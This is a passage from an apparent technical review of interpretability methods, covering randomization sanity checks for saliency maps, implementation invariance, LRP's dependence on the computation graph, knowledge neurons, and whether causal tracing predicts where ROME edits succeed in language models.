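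When Ye removed only the two most extreme parts of each kind, the results differed between the tasks. On reversal, performance fell by 36.4 points without the Heroes and by 10.1 without the Bloats. On sorting, it fell by 13.9 points without the Heroes and by 25.4 without the Bloats, although the second figure varied widely between runs. So removing the supposedly overrated Bloats did more harm on sorting, where gradients matched individual importance worst, and pruning them based on the individual tests would have badly damaged the model.

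These results all come from four-layer models on two algorithmic tasks. Ye argues that gradients should work best in such a simple setting and will probably do worse in language models, but didn't test any. Zhang and Wang's results for GPT-2 and Pythia show that gradient estimates do fail in language models, but without the same bias toward early layers.

### Noise, late representations and redundancy

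The claim that late layers give better explanations is about scores for words, which researchers mostly test by masking words. The claim that gradients overrate early layers is instead about scores for parts of the network, which they test by removing those parts. Either claim could be true without the other, and at least three mechanisms could contribute.

The backward pass can build up noise. A gradient at the embeddings depends on the derivatives of every layer above, and each derivative is accurate only for small changes. If every layer's slope were 10% too steep, the gradient would be too large by a factor of $1.1^5\approx1.6$ after five layers and $1.1^{12}\approx3.1$ after twelve. The SST experiment supports this explanation, because better rules in the upper layers improved the scores at the input. So does the finding that integrated gradients need fewer steps when the cut is late.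 The success of Shapley values on AG News also fits, because they start at the same early point but don't rely on slopes.

Noise alone makes early scores unreliable but doesn't systematically raise them. It could make them look large if the method discards the sign, as a gradient's length does, because random errors then no longer cancel. But this can't be the whole explanation for Ye's results, because gradients were also smaller in later layers on the reversal task, where they matched the effects of removal fairly well. The error also doesn't simply grow with the number of layers above, since it peaked in the middle of Pythia-410M.

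Late layers may also represent the task more directly, as Hou and Castanon propose. If a model combines "not" and "good" in layer 3 into a vector that means something like "bad", a score at layer 7 can show how the classifier uses that meaning without accounting for how the two words produced it. The map is cleaner, but it leaves out the lower-layer weights that combined the words. If this were the only cause, an exact method starting at the input should not have beaten the middle layers on AG News, and a bottleneck after layer 1 should not have been among the best on IMDB.

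Redundancy would remain a problem even if the gradients were perfect. Wherever a network has backups, the effect of removing one part alone can differ from that part's contribution. This mismatch occurred mostly in the second layer of Ye's models, whereas in the Chinchilla experiments compensation was strongest in the middle of the network. The weak results of leave-one-out on long reviews suggest that the same mismatch affects words.

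None of these studies separated the three explanations. Doing so would require scoring the same texts at every layer with both gradients and exact interventions, and removing groups as well as single words or heads. If late layers kept their advantage with exact interventions, this would support the explanation that their representations are closer to the task. If the advantage disappeared, noise in the gradients would be the more likely cause. If early heads looked unimportant when removed one at a time but essential when removed as a group, their low ranking would result from testing them singly and would not be evidence that gradients had overrated them.

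## Whether an attribution can tell one set of weights from another

Removing words or attention heads tests an attribution against the behavior of one trained model. Researchers can also keep the input the same and change the model's weights. If the scores stay the same, the attribution does not depend on the weights that were changed.

### Randomizing the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tried this on image classifiers. They computed an attribution map for an image, replaced some of the network's weights with random numbers, and computed the map again. In the cascading version of the test, they started with the layer nearest the output and kept randomizing further layers until no trained weights remained. In another version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others trained, to see whether a map depended on that particular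 layer.

Gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation works like an ordinary backward pass but sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, which produces crisp, attractive maps. It failed because these maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no training.

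The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input were mixed. In one photo of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The rank correlation between the old and new scores also stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs. When they included the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, a change that anyone judging the maps by eye would have missed.

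The outline survives because both methods multiply a gradient by the input, or by its difference from the baseline. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels are zero, so they score zero whatever the weights are. The digit's shape therefore appears in the map of any network.

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network learns nothing that helps with new images. Gradients and Grad-CAM changed again. Integrated gradients changed mainly in their signs and still traced the digit, so a person could easily mistake the result for a sensible explanation.

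#### Text and vision transformers

Text, unlike an image, has no outlines, and this affects the results of the cascading test. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran the test on a BERT model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of movie reviews. The integrated gradients changed as soon as they randomized the top layer, and the median cosine similarity to the original scores was close to zero.

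The researchers give two reasons. Embeddings have no strong visual structure for the multiplication to copy, and a token's score is a sum over the entries of its embedding, where positive and negative terms can cancel. The size of the embedding therefore doesn't determine the size of the score, whereas a black pixel always scores zero. Kokhlikyan and colleagues averaged their results over only ten examples, but this explanation should hold for token scores in general.

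For an image model, they also computed integrated gradients without multiplying by the input. After randomization, these maps were only about half as similar to the originals as the usual integrated gradients maps were. They recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication.

The result can also depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports the test on a vision transformer for medical images with all its weights randomized. Integrated gradients changed most, with a cosine similarity of 0.63 to the original map. The model's built-in attribution map would clearly fail the test on cosine similarity alone, at 0.96, but its ranking of the image patches correlated negatively with the original ranking, and the overlap between the top 10% of patches was 0.109, about what chance would produce.

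Cosine similarity is misleading for maps that are smooth and never negative. The scores $(1.0,\,1.1,\,0.9)$ and $(1.1,\,0.9,\,1.0)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.99 but a rank correlation of $-0.5$. A gradient-based version of attention rollout also had a cosine similarity near 1, even though its ranking deteriorated.

### What the randomization test can and can't establish

An attribution map can stay the same when a network's weights are randomized, even if the method is working correctly. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that in a typical image of a digit, the digit is the only object, so a trained network should rely on it and a random network may respond mostly to it too. The maps for the two networks can then be similar and both be correct.

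Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks that avoid this problem. In one, they placed two photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object that belonged to one of two groups. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso, which determined the answer, when applied to the trained network, but highlighted both objects when applied to a random one. It therefore passed the test, as did the plain gradient, and Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to separate methods.

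The examples show that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights, but on ordinary images it still didn't distinguish a trained network from a random one. Someone who has only an ordinary photo and its map therefore can't tell how much the map depends on training.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomization test to rank methods. In their experiments, randomizing the weights changed the attributions from guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP less than those from gradients and integrated gradients. But guided backpropagation and those versions of LRP were clearly better at predicting which parts of an image would lower the output when covered with blurred patches.

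One reason is that random, uncorrelated maps get close to the best possible score on the usual measure of image similarity, as Binder and colleagues proved. A program that generated random scores from a checksum of the model file would easily pass the test without explaining anything. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so some of their success on the test may have the same cause.

The other reason is that randomizing a layer can leave much of the network's behavior in place. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of ResNet-34, an image classifier, the new logits still correlated with the old ones. Most of the signal had bypassed the layer through a skip connection, which carries activations forward unchanged. A faithful map should therefore stay mostly the same, and the LRP map did. In a transformer, the residual stream bypasses every attention and MLP block, so randomizing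 a single layer of a language model can also leave much of its behavior intact.

Even without skip connections, large activations from the layers below tend to stay important. Suppose one activation is ten times as large as another, and a random layer gives each a weight drawn from the same bell curve. If the larger activation's contribution is positive, the smaller one has about a 3% chance of contributing more, according to Binder and colleagues' formula.

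They recommend using the test only to check whether randomization has an effect at all. Sarpong and Commey likewise call the test necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass it and still be uninformative.

### Comparing a trained network with random ones

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the comparison with random networks to interpretability research in general. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photos of people in social situations. Using the standard statistics of the time, they found brain activity that seemed to reflect the people's emotions, because they did not correct for the large number of comparisons.

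To avoid similar mistakes, the paper proposes running the same analysis on many copies of a network with random weights. If there are $B$ random networks and $k$ of them do at least as well as the trained one, then

$$p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

With 20 random networks, none of which matches the trained one, $p$ is $1/21$, or about 0.048.

The paper's experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of movie reviews much better than chance. But no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those for the same layer in 100 randomized copies of BERT. A random network still gives each word its own vector, and a probe can learn from those vectors which words are positive. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks.

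The results were better for geography. A probe that predicted the coordinates of places from the embeddings of Pythia-160m explained about 45% of the variation. After the embeddings passed through layers with random weights, the figure fell to about 38%. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added some information, but much of the geographical information was already present before the first layer.

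Applying this test to attributions requires care, because a good attribution method should describe a random network accurately too. The paper suggests measuring how well the scores correlate with the actual effects of interventions, and comparing the trained network's result with those of random networks. If the intervention is removing one word, leave-one-out correlates perfectly in every network, so $p$ would be 1 and the method would fail the test.

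A random network is more useful for testing what people conclude from the scores. Suppose someone takes a high score for "report" as evidence that a model has learned to match verbs with their subjects. If untrained copies of the model give "report" equally high scores, the high score doesn't support that conclusion.

### Different weights, same function

Randomization turns a working network into one that produces nonsense, so the two compute very different functions. It is harder to distinguish weights that compute the same function, and for many attribution methods it is impossible. The argument has two premises:

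1. If a method is implementation invariant, its scores for a given input and baseline depend only on the function that the network computes.
2. Different weights can compute the same function.

If two sets of weights compute the same function, an implementation-invariant method gives them the same scores on every input, so nobody can use the scores to tell which set a network has. Gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients, leave-one-out and Shapley values are all implementation-invariant.

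The second premise is easy to verify with a network that has one input and two weights:

$$f(x)=abx$$

The weights $(a,b)=(2,3)$ and $(a,b)=(1,6)$ both give a network that computes $6x$. The first network doubles the input and then triples the result, while the second leaves the input unchanged in its first layer and multiplies it by six in its second. At $x=2$, the gradient is 6 for both networks, and with a zero baseline the other four methods give both a score of 12. Every other pair of weights whose product is 6 gives the same values.

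Every attention head has a similar freedom. A head adds $\sum_j a_j\,x_jW_VW_O$ to the residual stream, so the value and output matrices affect the result only through their product. One can therefore insert an invertible matrix $M$ and its inverse between them, like the rotation in Ferrando and colleagues' two-matrix network:

$$W_VW_O=(W_VM)(M^{-1}W_O)$$

For example, let

$$W_V=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_O=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

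The new matrices are then

$$W_VM=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M^{-1}W_O=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the head gives all its attention to a token with the vector $(1,1)$, and the logit is the sum of the two entries of the head's output. The relevance in the table comes from LRP with the attention held fixed.

| | Original matrices | New matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Value vector | $(1,\,1)$ | $(1,\,2)$ |
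| Head's output | $(2,\,1)$ | $(2,\,1)$ |
| Logit | 3 | 3 |
| Relevance of the two value entries | $(2,\,1)$ | $(1,\,2)$ |
| Relevance of the token | 3 | 3 |

The token's score stays the same, as it would with the implementation-invariant methods, but the scores inside the head change, because the argument applies only to input scores. The first entry of the value vector looks twice as important as the second with the original matrices, and half as important with the new ones. The head does the same thing in both cases, so a ranking of individual value entries partly reflects an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

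In GPT-2 small, each head's value vector has 64 entries, so $M$ contains 4,096 numbers that one can choose almost freely. The 144 heads together have about 590,000 such numbers, or half a percent of the model's 124 million parameters. The query and key matrices have a similar freedom, but rotary encoding restricts it in newer models because it acts between them.

#### Whether the differences matter

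One objection is that such differences don't matter. For someone who wants to know what an attention head does, this is largely correct, because the product $W_VW_O$ contains the answer and is the same for both pairs of matrices. An attribution that changed with $M$ would be worse, because it would show a difference where the head's behavior has none.

But two networks with the same function can behave differently once someone modifies them. Take the networks with weights $(2,3)$ and $(1,6)$ and train each for one step on the input $x=1$, with a loss that falls as the output falls. With a loss slope of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the new weights are

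$$(2-0.3,\;3-0.2)=(1.7,\,2.8),\qquad (1-0.6,\;6-0.1)=(0.4,\,5.9)$$

The first network now computes $4.76x$ and the second $2.36x$. Every input attribution was the same for both before this step, so none could have been used to predict the difference. Pruning can also distinguish the networks, since setting every weight below 1.5 to zero leaves the first unchanged and breaks the second.

Redundancy is a more important case. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network in which two internal nodes, A and B, copy the same binary input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A network without B computes the same function but fails if A breaks, whereas the redundant network still works. This difference matters to anyone who plans to edit or repair a model, and no implementation-invariant score for the input can reveal it.

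Interventions inside the network can tell one set of weights from another. In the redundant network, "A", "B" and "both" are all correct answers to the question of which nodes are enough to reproduce the output. But setting A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1, which wouldn't happen if only B mattered. Setting B to 1 rules out "A" in the same way, leaving only "both". These interventions work because they force combinations of activations that no input produces, although in a large network it can be hard to know which combinations to try.

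#### What many attributions together can establish

Collecting attributions for many inputs provides more information about the weights. In the two-weight network, a gradient of 6 means that $ab=6$, which rules out $(2,2)$. More generally, the gradients at every possible input determine a function up to a constant, so attributions can narrow down the possible weights to those that compute a particular function. They can't narrow them down any further, because all the remaining sets of weights give the same scores on every input.

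In practice, nobody tests every input, so even the function stays uncertain. For example, $6x$ and $6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ have the same attributions at every positive input, so someone who tests only positive inputs can't tell them apart, although a single negative input would distinguish them.

### Models that are almost the same

Two separately trained language models never compute exactly the same function, so the argument doesn't strictly apply to them. Similar outputs don't guarantee similar gradients. For example, the functions $6x$ and $6x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differ by more than 0.01, but their slopes can differ by as much as 10.

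Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) proved in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* that if two sufficiently smooth models make nearly the same next-token predictions, the derivatives of their outputs with respect to the input embeddings must also be similar.

They also estimated these derivatives for 16 models from six families. They used gradients to measure each token's total influence on the predictions at later positions, ignoring the sign. On average, a model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the consensus of the other models. Among models with the same tokenizer, pairs with more similar predictions also had more similar scores.

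A simpler token score, based on how much attention each token receives, agreed even more closely across models. Gradient scores from Mamba and RWKV-4, two architectures without attention, matched this attention-based score about as well as a transformer's gradient scores did. So these token scores seem to depend largely on the text and the task of predicting it. We can't learn much about one model's weights from a score that many independently trained models share.

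*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) found much less agreement. It ranked words by how sensitive a model's output was to them, and compared seven models, including GPT-4, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from $-0.07$ to 0.44. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because comparing a model with a consensus averages out the peculiarities of individual models. Maiorca and colleagues also added up each token's influence over all later positions, which should make the scores more stable. Where scores differ between models, they show that the models respond differently to the words, but not which weights are responsible.

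Scores for attention heads behave differently. Maiorca and colleagues calculated each head's share of a model's total attention, weighted by the size of the head's output to the residual stream, then grouped the heads by depth to get a profile for each model. Profiles from two halves of a set of documents had a correlation of 0.99 within the same model, but only 0.37 between models of different architectures. Such a profile is a good way to identify a model, but it doesn't explain any particular output and needn't show what the weights do.

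### Equally accurate models with conflicting explanations

Two models can have the same accuracy but compute very different functions. Suppose that in a set of film reviews, "gripping" and "clever" always occur together. One classifier might learn to use only "gripping" and another only "clever". Both classify every review correctly, but their attributions differ. Each attribution correctly shows which word its classifier learned to use, which can't be determined from accuracy on these reviews. The classifiers' predictions would differ on a review that contained only one of the two words.

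Madsen and colleagues consider such conflicts a serious problem for post-hoc explanation because the explanation depends on which of many equally good models training happened to produce. Any decision based on the explanation, such as how to edit the model, is therefore unstable too. Their concept layer gives every training run the same list of concepts and the same way of adding up contributions, which makes explanations from different runs easier to compare. It doesn't guarantee that the runs will use the same concepts for the same output, and it shouldn't if the models really work differently.

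It is also possible to alter an attribution without changing the prediction that it explains.

### Scores that depend on the computation graph

Methods that aren't implementation invariant escape the argument, so they might seem better suited to studying parameters. LRP is one of them, and You and colleagues give a simple example of how its scores depend on the computation graph:

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=x_1x_2x_3,\qquad (x_1,x_2,x_3)=(2,3,4)$$

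The output is 24. AttnLRP gives half the relevance of a product to each factor. If the software multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ first, $x_3$ gets 12 and the product $x_1x_2$ gets 12, which leaves 6 each for $x_1$ and $x_2$. If it multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first, $x_1$ gets 12 and the others get 6 each.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, computed as $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
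| AttnLRP, computed as $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out, zero baseline | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Nothing in the function itself justifies giving one of the three factors twice as much relevance as each of the others. Both AttnLRP results are complete, so checking their totals wouldn't reveal the problem.

You et al. then looked for the same effect in a trained network. Standard attention applies a softmax between two matrix multiplications, which fixes their order. Linear attention omits the softmax, so the output can be computed as either $(QK^{\mathsf T})V$ or $Q(K^{\mathsf T}V)$, where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values of all positions. They computed attributions for both orders in a small linear-attention network that recognized handwritten digits with 85% accuracy.

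The AttnLRP scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, while for integrated gradients and leave-one-out, each method's scores for the two versions had a correlation of 1. Integrated gradients is implementation invariant, but its scores still had a correlation of $-0.37$ with the leave-one-out scores. The correlation between AttnLRP and leave-one-out was close to zero with either order (0.07 and $-0.07$).

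#### Whether this dependence reflects learning

The two versions in this experiment shared all their weights and differed only in the order of multiplication, which a programmer might choose for speed, so the difference in scores can't reflect anything the network learned. The arbitrary constant in the softmax scores, which moved relevance from one token's score to another's, had nothing to do with learning either. Conversely, LRP gives the input all the relevance both in the network with weights $(2,3)$ and in the one with weights $(1,6)$. Whether scores depend on the computation graph is therefore a separate question from whether they depend on the parameters.

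You et al. treat this sensitivity as a flaw to remove. They suggest passing relevance through a larger attention block in one step instead of dividing it at each multiplication. Researchers already do something similar in convolutional networks, merging certain normalization layers with neighboring layers before applying LRP.

If two networks have the same architecture and the same code, any remaining difference in their scores must come from the weights. In that case, a graph-dependent method can detect something that an implementation-invariant one can't. Consider two networks of the form $y=h_1-h_2$, with inputs that are never negative:

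$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\quad h_2=0\qquad\text{or}\qquad h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

Both networks compute $y=x_1$, but the one on the right also takes in $x_2$ and then cancels it. At $(1,1)$, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives $(1,0)$ for both. A version of LRP that follows only positive contributions gives $(1,0)$ for the left network and $(0.5,\,0.5)$ for the right.

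The second result reflects a real difference in the weights, but it is easy to misread. A high score for $x_2$ suggests that changing $x_2$ would change the output, and here it wouldn't. A network that averages $x_1$ and $x_2$ also gets $(0.5,\,0.5)$ at this input, and its output does depend on $x_2$. Telling the two networks apart requires looking at the hidden activations or changing the input.

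This ambiguity arises because an input's score adds up everything that arrives at it along every path. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) instead compares the paths, by describing the backward pass as a distribution over paths from the output to the input and measuring the distance between two networks' distributions. In the cascading randomization test on image models, this distance separated trained networks from randomized ones even where their attribution maps looked alike.

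So the backward pass can contain more information about the weights than the finished map does. But a distance between path distributions doesn't show which weights caused it, and a large distance doesn't always mean that the networks work differently. In the attention example, changing the value and output matrices moved relevance between the two value entries without affecting the head's output. That change would presumably show up as a difference in a comparison of paths too.

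## Whether attributions to internal parts locate the weights that matter

Scores for input words can't show which weights produced an output, so researchers also score parts inside the network, such as neurons and layers. Tracing a fact to one MLP neuron in BERT-base, for example, would narrow the search from about 110 million parameters to the roughly 1,500 in that neuron's column of $W_{\text{in}}$ and row of $W_{\text{out}}$. If the fact depends on those weights, changing them should change the model's output.

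### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched BERT-base for the neurons behind individual facts. They gave it sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and applied integrated gradients to the MLP neurons at the position of the blank. If $\bar h$ is a neuron's normal activation and $P(h)$ is the probability of "Dublin" when the activation is $h$, the neuron's score is

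$$\phi=\bar h\int_0^1 P'(\alpha\bar h)\,d\alpha=P(\bar h)-P(0)$$

The formula changes only one neuron, so by completeness the score equals the drop in probability from switching that neuron off. In practice, the scores may only approximate this drop. Dai and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds per fact, which is too little time to vary 36,864 neurons one by one, so their software probably varied many at once.

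A neuron can get a high score because it responds to grammar or to a particular word in the prompt. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues used several phrasings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of them. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. That number is weak evidence about how BERT stores facts, because they adjusted the filter for each relation until the average was between two and five.

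The overlap between the neurons selected for different facts is more informative. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared 0.09. When Dai and colleagues selected the most active neurons instead, the averages were 2.85 and 1.92.

Switching off a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to the most active neurons changed the probability by less than 2%. The suppression result is partly circular, since the attribution scores used to choose the neurons already estimate the effect of switching them off. In a more independent test on web text, the knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on texts that mentioned both halves of a fact, with the answer hidden, and 0.019 on texts that mentioned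 only the first half.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same procedure to grammar and found equally localized results. One neuron in BERT was among those selected for every noun paired with "these" or "those". Another was selected for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with "that". Switching off the first neuron also made "scattered" less likely, although "scattered" can come before a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron therefore seems to track which words usually occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

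These edits rarely changed the model's choice. On four sets of agreement sentences, the share of correct choices fell by at most 5.2 percentage points, from 100% to 94.8%. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation in which knowledge-neuron edits succeeded in only 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because an answer that starts out much more probable than the alternatives can lose 29% of its probability and still be the most probable.

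Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge, a conclusion that depends partly on how one defines knowledge. The low success rates matter more here, because they suggest the method finds weights that contribute to an answer but usually don't control it.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used interventions instead of gradients. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

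1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the software saves all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, the noise is still there, but the software puts back one saved activation vector and lets the later layers respond.

The score of the restored vector is

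$$P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle})-P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

If the probability is 0.1% with noise and 40% after restoring a vector, that vector's effect is about 40 percentage points. The test restores information, as an insertion curve does. Attribution patching can estimate such effects from gradients.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the effect of MLP outputs peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention in later layers copies them to the end of the prompt.

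Dai and colleagues had found most knowledge neurons in BERT's top layers. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Dai and colleagues examined a different model and looked only at the position where it fills in the answer.

#### Editing the traced layer

Causal tracing scores activations, and a vector at layer 15 depends on the weights of all the layers up to that point. To test whether an MLP's weights could hold a fact, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats $W_{\text{out}}$ as a lookup table. The neuron activations at the subject's last token are the key $k_*$, and the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream is the value. ROME first searches for a value $v_*$ that would make the model say "Paris" instead of "Seattle". It then changes the matrix so that the key produces this value:

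$$W_{\text{out}}'=W_{\text{out}}+\frac{(k_*C^{-1})^{\mathsf T}\,(v_*-k_*W_{\text{out}})}{k_*C^{-1}k_*^{\mathsf T}}$$

The matrix $C$ summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, which helps ROME to disturb other facts as little as possible.

For a small example, let $C$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ both be the $2\times2$ identity matrix, with $k_*=(1,0)$ and $v_*=(0,1)$. Then

$$W_{\text{out}}'=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

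The key $(1,0)$ now produces $(0,1)$, as intended, and the unrelated key $(0,1)$ produces the same value as before. But the value for the similar key $(0.6,\,0.8)$ changes from $(0.6,\,0.8)$ to $(0,\,1.4)$, so an edit to one subject can also change the values for related subjects.

In a test of 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, the new false answer became more likely than the true one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the researchers rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the true answer remained more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits based on knowledge neurons made the false answer more likely in only 28.7% of cases, barely more than the 22.2% without any edit.

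When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different tokens and layers, it worked best at the subject's last token, and edits generalized best around layer 18. This roughly matched the average causal traces, so they took it as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

Niu and colleagues showed that the edits can be narrow. After an edit made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Meng and colleagues had already noted that ROME's edits work in only one direction.

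### Whether tracing predicts where to edit

Agreement between averages doesn't show that tracing can find the right layer for a particular fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 28-layer model with six billion parameters. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect and tried a ROME edit at each of nine layers. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the layers that ROME and a related method usually edit (4 to 9). If tracing showed where to edit, an edit at layer 6 should have worked best for the facts with the strongest tracing effects there.

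They measured success by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability an edit achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

For example, raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.97 gives a score of 0.97. The correlation between this score and the tracing effect was $-0.13$ at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers.

| Used to predict the rewrite score | Share of variance explained |
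|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Scores therefore varied little within most layers, leaving little for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also found no useful relationship when they measured success on paraphrases or similar subjects, or when they used GPT-2 XL or a second dataset.

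They then made the editing task more like tracing by erasing a fact, strengthening it, or training the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, instead of inserting a false answer. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was strongest for the task with noise, but even there, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

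Causal tracing helped reveal the importance of the subject's last token, which is also a good position for ROME edits, and Hase and colleagues don't conclude that the method is wrong. In their view, tracing shows where a model carries information during a run, while editing depends on where an intervention works best. If so, a successful edit at one layer doesn't confirm that the layer stored the original fact.

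### Tests from 2026

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, compared causal tracing with a method that uses gradients with respect to the weights. For a layer with weights $\theta_L$, their score is

$$\phi_L=\sum_i\nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\text{old answer}_i)\cdot\nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\text{new answer}_i)$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss and the sum covers a sample of planned edits. The score is high when the old and new answers both have large gradients in the layer and these gradients point in similar directions.

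On GPT-2 XL, layers chosen this way did better overall than layers chosen by tracing in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and editing method, though the average gain was only about 2%. On one dataset, they raised the success rate for Gemma3-12B by 19%. Tracing still beat a random choice of layer. It also clearly beat SaLEM, an older gradient method, on a dataset of biographies, so gradient methods don't always choose better layers than tracing.

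Datta and colleagues also found that a single fixed layer often works almost as well as the best layer for each fact. On one question-answering dataset, GPT-2 XL's success rate was 99.9% with the fixed layer and 100% with the best layer for each fact. The gap was larger on the biographies, where the rates were 82.6% and 89.0%. The best fixed layer depended much more on the model than on the dataset, which fits Hase and colleagues' finding that the choice of layer matters more than the individual trace.

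*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that how closely tracing scores match editing success across layers depends on the model. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream still worked well in later layers where tracing scores had fallen. Gradient attribution and removing MLPs gave results consistent with tracing in both models, so a fault in tracing is unlikely to explain the difference. LLaDA's high correlation describes the overall pattern across layers, so it doesn't show that tracing can identify the best layer for editing an individual fact.

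Researchers continue to use tracing to design editing methods. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in GPT-J and found the strongest effects in layers 2–4 for formulas and descriptions, but in layers 13–15 for concrete instances. Its method therefore edits different layers for each. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of choosing which layers to edit in Gemma3. Edits succeeded 95.2% of the time with tracing, 94.8% with the last three layers, and 96.0% with a method that selects layers for each input. On a separate measure of generalization, tracing scored 75.0 and the last three layers scored 70.9.

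The result of a trace can also depend on the prompt's wording. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, traced GPT-2 XL's knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is to layer 16 with one phrasing, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. They tried only a handful of prompts, but such shifts would be odd if a trace showed where the weights store a fact, because the weights don't change with the wording.

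### Why the best place to edit can be elsewhere

Suppose that when a model reads "Space Needle", layer 5 adds 3 to the logit for "Seattle" and layer 9 adds nothing to any city's logit. In a trace, restoring layer 5's output brings back the right answer and restoring layer 9's output has no effect, so the trace correctly identifies layer 5. But editing layer 9 to add 5 to the logit for "Paris" can still change the answer, because this outweighs the 3 that layer 5 continues to add for "Seattle".

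Layer 5 might even be a bad place for the edit. Its weights may also serve many other facts, or later layers may compensate for the change, as in the Hydra effect. The best place to edit depends on what else the weights do and how the rest of the network responds, which a trace of the original fact doesn't measure.

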